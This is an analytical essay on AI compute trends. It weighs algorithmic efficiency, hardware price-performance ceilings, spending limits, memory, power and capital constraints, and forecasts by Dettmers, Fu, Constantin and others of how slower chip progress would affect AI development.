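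This result complicates the formula in which effective compute is training compute times algorithmic efficiency. If a method helps more at larger scale, part of the apparent algorithmic progress comes from spending more on compute. A laboratory with a small budget would have gained much less from the same inventions. The measured rate of progress also depends on which method is used as the baseline, because transformers show much larger gains over LSTMs than over earlier transformers.

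Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, tracked what it cost to run language models on tests of science, mathematics and programming. From April 2024 to November 2025, the price of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year among the models that offered the best value. Some of that fall came from competition cutting profit margins. To remove this effect, the researchers looked only at models that anyone may download and run, whose prices should stay close to the cost of the hardware. After they also adjusted for falling hardware prices, the remaining fall was about 3-fold a year.

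That agreement with Ho and colleagues is partly a coincidence, because one study measured the compute needed to train a model and the other measured the cost of using it. A company can make a model cheaper to use by training a small model to imitate a large one, but this doesn't make the large one cheaper to train. The estimated fall in prices also varied with performance, from 1.7-fold a year for the lowest scores on the science test to 31-fold a year for the highest.

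| Study | What it measured | Period | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Training compute to match AlexNet | 2012–2019 | 1.7 times |
| Ho and colleagues | Training compute for a given error in predicting text | 2012–2023 | 2.7 times (1.8 to 5.3) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | The same, for small models | 2012–2023 | Under 1.5 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | The same, extrapolated to large models | 2012–2023 | 2.1 times |
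| Gundlach and colleagues, 2026 | Cost of running a model at a given score | 2024–2025 | About 3 times |

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many tests on one scale to compare models that had no test in common. Their estimates of algorithmic progress were higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. For large models, a fair summary is that algorithmic progress multiplies effective compute by 2 to 3 a year. At a factor of 3, total effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and cheaper hardware supplies only 10 to 15 percent of that growth.

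Users also paid more for better results. The price of reaching a given score fell, but the cost of running the best models rose 3- to 18-fold a year because they were larger and generated more text before answering. Gundlach and colleagues associated about half of the measured progress on the science test with this higher spending.

### Shares and causes

Cheaper hardware was important, even though its share of the growth is small on a logarithmic scale. If the performance a dollar buys grows 1.3-fold a year, it grows about 30-fold in 13 years. Without that growth, a machine as powerful as Colossus would have cost about $210 billion instead of $7 billion. With a growth rate of 1.49-fold a year, the figure is over $1 trillion. It is hard to imagine anyone building it at either price.

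Spending also depended partly on the hardware, since better machines produced AI that attracted further investment. GPUs that a graduate student could afford made AlexNet possible, and results like AlexNet's persuaded companies to spend more. The percentages divide up the growth, but they don't measure how much of this investment would have happened if chips had stopped improving in 2010.

A forecast of AI computing based on hardware trends in the late 2000s would have been too low. Sevilla and colleagues' trend for training compute before 2010 ends at about 2 × 10^14 FLOP and doubles every 21 months, close to the pace of Moore's law. Extended by 15 years, it gives a little under 10^17 FLOP for training a typical system in 2025. Training AlexNet in 2012 took five times as much, on two graphics cards made for video games.

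## What slower chip gains imply for AI forecasts

Forecasters now treat hardware as one of three inputs, whose yearly growth factors multiply:

growth of effective compute = growth of price-performance × growth of spending × growth of algorithmic efficiency

Kurzweil and Moravec fixed the budget at $1,000, so all the growth in computing power had to come from better chips. In a forecast with three inputs, slower chip gains still delay the predicted date, but the length of the delay depends on the other two inputs.

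### Two ceilings on chip progress

Karnofsky's organisation, Open Philanthropy, commissioned the brain-based forecast, a 2020 model by its researcher Ajeya Cotra. According to Epoch AI, Cotra expected the price of compute to fall until a dollar bought about a million times as much as in 2020, and then to level off. Her estimate counted gains from specialised chips and cheaper production as well as smaller transistors.

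Gains since 2020 have been too small to test that ceiling. If performance per dollar grows 1.3-fold a year, a dollar in 2026 buys about 5 times as much computing as in 2020, and the millionfold gain takes until about 2073. At 1.49-fold a year, a dollar in 2026 buys about 11 times as much, and the millionfold gain takes until about 2055. The ceiling therefore affects forecasts for the second half of the century far more than forecasts for the 2030s.

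Epoch AI's model of physical limits to GPUs puts the ceiling on performance much nearer. The model runs 1,000 simulations, each with a randomly drawn minimum transistor size, mostly between 0.7 and 3 nanometres. In the median simulation, transistors stop shrinking around 2030. Designers can still fit more cores on a chip by using fewer transistors in each, until they reach the minimum per core around 2033. After that, performance stays flat.

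The model uses the process node to measure transistor size because node names and the smallest transistor dimension had historically fallen together. But if TSMC's node names were actual lengths, going from 3 to 2 nanometres would have made transistors 2.25 times as dense, whereas TSMC claims at least 1.15 times for a mixed chip. Shrinking has therefore contributed less than the model assumed, while matrix units and larger packages, which it left out, have contributed more. Rubin's 32-bit rate is within the predicted range of 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s only because the package contains two pieces of silicon, each of which performs about 0.65 × 10^14 FLOP/s.

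Epoch AI also expressed its ceiling as 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP per dollar. That range is the total FLOP a GPU at the ceiling would perform in three years of continuous use, so it is correct only if the GPU costs one dollar. For a $10,000 GPU, the ceiling is 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP per dollar.

The top of the range is only 29 times the 32-bit rate of Nvidia's RTX 3090, a graphics card from 2020. If both ceilings are right, most of Cotra's millionfold gain must come from something other than smaller transistors and more cores.

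### If spending stops growing

Suppose again that training compute grows 5-fold a year, 1.3-fold from cheaper chips and 3.8-fold from higher spending, and that algorithmic efficiency grows 3-fold a year. The table shows what happens if chips stop getting cheaper, spending stops growing, or both.

| Case | Training compute, per year | Effective compute, per year | Time for a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
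| All trends continue | 5 times | 15 times | 2.6 years |
| Chips stop getting cheaper | 3.8 times | 11.5 times | 2.8 years |
| Spending stops growing | 1.3 times | 3.9 times | 5.1 years |
| Both stop | 1 time | 3 times | 6.3 years |

When spending stops growing, growth falls from 15-fold to 3.9-fold a year, which is half the original rate on a log scale (log 3.9 ÷ log 15 = 0.50). If price-performance stops improving completely but developers keep raising their budgets as before, growth slows by only 10 percent. The end of price-performance gains matters mainly because each further increase in compute then costs more, so budgets stop growing sooner.

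These figures assume that algorithmic progress continues at the same pace whatever happens to compute. There are two reasons to doubt this. Researchers test new methods by training models, which takes compute. Some inventions also help much more in large models than in small ones, as Gundlach and Fogelson found for transformers.

A simple way to relax the assumption is to let a share *s* of algorithmic progress, on a log scale, rise and fall with the growth of compute. When compute growth drops from 5-fold to 1.3-fold a year, it falls to 16 percent of its former rate on that scale. Algorithmic efficiency then grows each year by a factor of

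3^(1 − *s* + 0.16*s*)

If half of algorithmic progress depends on compute, the yearly gain from algorithms falls from 3-fold to 1.9-fold. Effective compute then grows 2.5-fold a year, a third of the original rate, and a 1,000-fold gain takes 7.7 years. If all algorithmic progress depends on compute, effective compute grows less than 1.6-fold a year and the same gain takes almost 16 years. Nobody has measured this share, *s*, well, and its value affects the result more than any plausible change in chip progress.

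### Arguments for a slowdown

In 2023 Sarah Constantin argued in Asterisk that transistors would stop shrinking around 2030 for two independent reasons. Lithography would reach its finest resolution, and gates would reach 4 to 5 nanometres, short enough for random heat to switch a transistor on and off. Gates in the most advanced chips are still at least twice that long, so the heat limit is further away than she thought, but growth in transistor density slowed anyway.

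In one of Constantin's scenarios for 2040, which she considered moderately likely, manufacturers stack transistors in layers, Moore's law continues, and GPU speed grows by five orders of magnitude. That growth would require speed to double every 13 months from 2022 to 2040, while doubling every two years would yield only a 512-fold gain. In her pessimistic scenario, GPUs become two orders of magnitude faster by 2030 and then stop improving.

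In her most restrictive case, memory bandwidth limited the growth of training compute. Over 20 years, arithmetic speed had grown 90,000-fold and memory bandwidth only 30-fold. In a six-month training run that kept its GPUs busy 60 percent of the time, moving data took about two and a half months. If developers could not let that time grow much, training compute could grow only 3-fold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040, and GPT-5 might not arrive until 2040. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and by then Grok 4 had been trained with about 25 times as much compute as GPT-4.

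The calculation failed because it applied a limit on one chip to the whole training run. Each GPU has its own memory, so a cluster with twice as many chips has twice the total memory bandwidth. Constantin did allow that better software could loosen the limit, and in that case she expected compute to grow by two to three orders of magnitude by 2030.

Her premise about returns has held up better. She cited OpenAI's 2020 finding that ten times the compute lowers a language model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by about 11 percent. At that rate, halving the loss takes almost a million times the compute. A developer whose compute grows 5-fold a year gets ten times as much in 17 months, but at 1.3-fold a year the same increase takes almost nine years.

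Other forecasters expect limits on spending to cause the slowdown after about 2028. They reason that a company might build a $140 billion training system by then but could not keep multiplying that sum. Such a system would perform about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, 75 times as much as Colossus, and could train a model with 5 × 10^28 FLOP, 100 times the compute used to train Grok 4. Growth of 3.55-fold a year from 2022 to 2028 would increase the compute of the largest systems 2,000-fold. If spending then stayed constant and price-performance grew 1.4-fold a year, the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

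Counting chips instead of dollars gives a somewhat faster result. If the world's production of AI chips grows 1.3-fold a year and each square millimetre becomes 1.2 times as productive, available compute grows 1.56-fold a year, and the second 2,000-fold increase arrives around 2045. The two methods differ partly because chip prices include large profits, which would shrink if demand stopped growing. If chip makers' avoidable profit is 60 percent of a system's cost, removing all of it would let the same money buy 2.5 times as much. At 1.4-fold growth a year, this would be a one-time saving of less than three years. Flat sales could also reduce the research budgets that produce better chips, which would make even the 1.4-fold rate too optimistic.

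The philosopher Toby Ord also expects appreciable slowing from 2027. In earlier essays he argued that reasoning models owe much of their recent improvement to using more computation for each answer. Users pay for that computation every time they ask a question, whereas a developer pays for training once.

### Are GPU gains nearly used up?

Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, is known for methods that run neural networks on low-precision numbers. Dettmers (2026) recalls in *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* that the results of his research on number formats eventually went into Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. In his December 2025 essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, he argued that such gains were almost exhausted.

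His argument starts with data movement. A chip has to bring distant numbers together before it can combine them, and he holds that the resources this takes grow with the square of the distance. Smaller transistors reduce the resources needed for arithmetic much faster than those needed for movement. A chip designer could therefore add far more arithmetic capacity than the memory could ever keep supplied with data.

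Dettmers thinks GPU performance per cost peaked around 2018. Since then, he says, Nvidia has added features that each give a one-time gain, such as matrix units, high-bandwidth memory and shorter number formats. With formats below 4 bits, he expects designers to have to trade speed against memory. Better ways of connecting chips in racks and data centres could still help, but he expects those gains to run out in 2026 or 2027.

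The date of 2018 is wrong if it refers to performance per dollar, which Epoch AI estimates roughly doubled in the year after mid-2024, even after adjusting for shorter number formats. Dettmers's list of one-off features is much stronger evidence for his case. Rubin, which came out after his essay, fits his case because its 16-bit rate rose only as much as its transistor count.

Dettmers concluded from this that AI had perhaps one or two years of scaling left. He accepts that larger models perform better, but argues that each equal step of improvement takes a multiple of the previous resources. He believes exponential progress in GPUs used to offset this, so developers' costs rose only roughly in line with the results. Cost data contradict his account of past costs. Training costs have grown 2.4- to 3.5-fold a year, and cheaper hardware supplied well under half of the growth in compute.

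If hardware stopped getting cheaper, the timing would therefore change less than he suggests. Suppose a developer can raise its budget by at most another 20-fold. If it needs 5 times as much compute each year and chips improve 1.3-fold a year, it reaches that limit in 2.2 years. If chips stop improving, it reaches the limit in 1.9 years. Scaling may well hit a limit in the late 2020s, but this would be mostly because of the size of budgets.

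### Reasons to expect more progress

Dan Fu, who leads Together AI's low-level GPU programming team, replied within days. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his case. State-of-the-art training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, often reach only about 20 percent of their chips' peak rate, and running finished models often reaches less than 10 percent. Developers had also hardly begun to train with 4-bit numbers. Fu added that existing models lag behind the hardware, because companies trained them on older chips and had not yet used clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest GPUs.

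Low utilisation leaves limited room for improvement. A program running at 20 percent utilisation can become at most five times as fast on the same chip, and realistically perhaps three times. If 4-bit training doubles the speed again, the combined gain is 6-fold. Price-performance growing 1.3-fold a year takes almost seven years to improve that much, but training compute growing 5-fold a year takes only 13 months. Fu's figures refute the claim that existing chips are fully used, but they don't show what would sustain growth in the 2030s.

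Better software can also ease the shortage of memory bandwidth that Dettmers describes. For example, FlashAttention, which Fu helped develop, reorganises a central step of a transformer so that the chip reads memory less often. Asterisk reports that it tripled the training speed of GPT-2, though it helps most large models less because that step accounts for only about a fifth of their training cost.

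The two men debated in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* They still disagreed about GPUs, but both thought that AI agents were already very useful. Fu said that agents could now help write GPU programs, which he called the "final boss" of programming. If he is right, AI can speed up the software work that raises utilisation.

An earlier case for continued progress, made in 2021 by a writer known as Veedrac, focused more on transistors. Veedrac argued that manufacturers could probably still raise transistor density 20- to 100-fold, with the upper figure depending on whether they could stack circuits without losing too much to wiring and power. Four years later, Veedrac reassessed the argument and found very little progress in density. Veedrac had underestimated how much the stall in SRAM would hold chips back. The industry roadmap had also delayed a half-pitch of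 8 nanometres from 2028 to 2033, and several new kinds of memory that looked promising in 2021 had failed.

Veedrac's other claims were more accurate. AI chips had become so much faster that it was hard to tell how much of the gain came from smaller transistors. Companies had also proved willing to buy far more silicon, as Veedrac had expected. Veedrac was therefore right to forecast more AI computing, although too optimistic about transistors. Bostrom's supercomputer forecast had similarly proved right even though clock speeds stopped rising.

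Some forecasters expect AI to speed up its own development enough to outweigh slower hardware. In early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The term refers to the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The project based the change partly on newly tested models and an updated measure of the length of tasks AI can complete.

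In the central case, where compute grows only 1.3-fold a year, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 11.5-fold a year to keep effective compute growing 15-fold. On a log scale, that is 2.2 times the current rate of algorithmic progress. If half of that progress depends on compute, AI would have to speed up research 3.8-fold to make up for the shortage of experiments as well.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether AI will automate a large part of research before spending levels off. If it does so by 2028, the slowdown in hardware may come too late to matter much. If spending levels off first, AI researchers would have less compute for experiments, and automation would take longer.

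### What limits computing in 2026

Developers in 2026 have trouble getting enough memory, electricity and capital. Each shortage comes partly from chip physics and partly from limits that more factories, power stations or money could fix.

| Limit | Chip physics | Supply |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | How many bits fit on a square millimetre | Factories that make DRAM and stack it |
| Electricity | Operations per joule | Power stations and grid connections |
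| Capital | Operations per dollar of manufacturing cost | Revenue, profits and investors' willingness to pay |

Memory was already scarce when 2026 began. In October 2025 SK Hynix, a leading maker of high-bandwidth memory, said it had sold its entire output for 2026. Manufacturers know how to make the chips, and the shortage is mainly due to a lack of factories, which take years to build. Physical limits make it worse, because DRAM density now doubles only about once a decade, so a large increase in memory requires more silicon or more layers. Processors have been less of a constraint. In 2025 AI chips used perhaps 5 to 10 percent of TSMC's most advanced capacity, which left the company room to shift production from phone and computer chips to AI chips.

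Electricity supply is also a problem in the short run. The power demand of leading AI supercomputers has doubled every year. The largest, Colossus, needed 300 megawatts in March 2025. If the trend continues, the largest machine in 2030 will need 9.6 gigawatts, or about 2 percent of average US electricity consumption. Developers can spread a training run over several sites, but this doesn't reduce the total power needed.

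How quickly power demand grows depends on chip efficiency. If performance keeps growing 2.5-fold a year but operations per joule stop improving, power demand also grows 2.5-fold a year, and the largest machine needs 29 gigawatts in 2030. Efficiency already shows signs of stalling at higher precision. If Rubin uses twice as much power as Blackwell, as estimated, it performs 1.75 times as many 4-bit operations per joule but no more 16-bit operations per joule.

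Capital has grown fastest and has the clearest limit. According to Tom's Hardware, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77 percent more than in 2025. Four more years of growth at that rate would bring their annual spending to $7 trillion, roughly 6 percent of the world economy. The cost of the largest training runs has risen even faster than total capital spending, which can continue only while those runs take up a growing share of it.

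In 2026, AI computing is limited mostly by supply shortages, which usually ease as manufacturers respond to high prices by expanding, although this can take several years. A physical limit on chips, however, persists until engineers find a different design, and slower chip progress means that each further gain in computing requires more factories, electricity and money.

### If more compute buys less

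A slowdown would also affect who has access to the best AI. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compared a leading developer with someone who always spends $1,000 on training. They used a formula fitted to language models:

loss = 1,070 × *C*^−0.155 + 1.7

*C* is effective compute, and 1.7 is the loss that remains however much a developer spends. Both developers start with $1,000. Better hardware and algorithms multiply the effective compute each dollar buys by 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.9 a year. The leading developer also raises its spending 3.6-fold a year.

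At first the gap in loss between the two models widens, because the leader's compute grows faster. But as the leader's loss approaches 1.7, more compute hardly helps, while the small developer continues to improve. With these numbers, the gap peaks at 0.20 after 3.3 years and falls to 0.09 after ten, when the leader is spending more than 300,000 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues found that the gap would change little if the leader's spending stopped growing after five years.

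The gap closes even faster for people who only want to run a model. Under the paper's assumptions, the size of the model a user can afford at a fixed price per word grows about 9-fold a year. In data from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, cheap models had moved closer to the best ones on a broad knowledge test since 2023 and 2024. The results were inconclusive when the researchers compared models by number of weights instead of price.

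The calculation for training is probably too favourable to small developers, because it gives them the full 2.8-fold yearly gain from better algorithms. In later experiments, Gundlach found gains below 1.5-fold a year for small models. With a 1.5-fold yearly gain, the gap peaks at 0.37 after more than four years and is still about 0.25 after ten, almost three times as large as in the original calculation.

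A small gap in loss can also mean a large difference in ability. Suppose one model completes each step of a task correctly 99 percent of the time and another 98 percent. On a task of 100 steps, the first succeeds 37 percent of the time and the second 13 percent. Gundlach and colleagues found that the leader keeps its advantage longer on tasks with several steps. They were unsure whether their result applies to reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error and can go beyond imitating human text, or to contests where a slight edge decides who wins.

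If capabilities spread, rules that apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP will miss a growing number of capable models. Expensive hardware would also give the largest companies less protection from competitors. Dettmers raised this risk, citing the Chinese developers Moonshot AI and Z.ai as evidence that smaller firms could get close to the best models with far fewer resources.

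### Signs of a hardware slowdown

Training compute is a poor early indicator that slower chip progress is holding back AI, because outside estimates of it can be wrong by a factor of two or three and a shortfall that large would take years to develop. If price-performance stopped growing today and spending stayed on its current trend, training compute would fall to a third of its old trend only after about four years. If spending stopped growing instead, the same shortfall would appear within ten months. A sudden drop in the growth of training compute is therefore much more likely to come from budgets, supply shortages or a decision to pause training than from physical limits on chips.

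Chip specifications and prices would reveal a hardware slowdown sooner. The clearest sign would be two successive generations with almost no gain in operations per dollar or per joule, measured at the same number format and adjusted for changes in profit margins. Judging by its 16-bit figures, Rubin looks like the first such generation for energy, although its power consumption is an estimate. If memory prices stay high after new factories open, that would also suggest a physical limit, while a fall would show that the cause was a supply shortage.

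Researchers would also need evidence from algorithms and capabilities to show that slower chip gains are holding back AI itself. If they are, algorithmic progress should slow at laboratories whose compute stops growing and continue at those that keep adding compute, and Epoch AI's capability index should rise by less than its recent 14 points a year. If the index kept rising at that pace for several years after compute growth slowed, better algorithms or AI-assisted research would have made up the difference.
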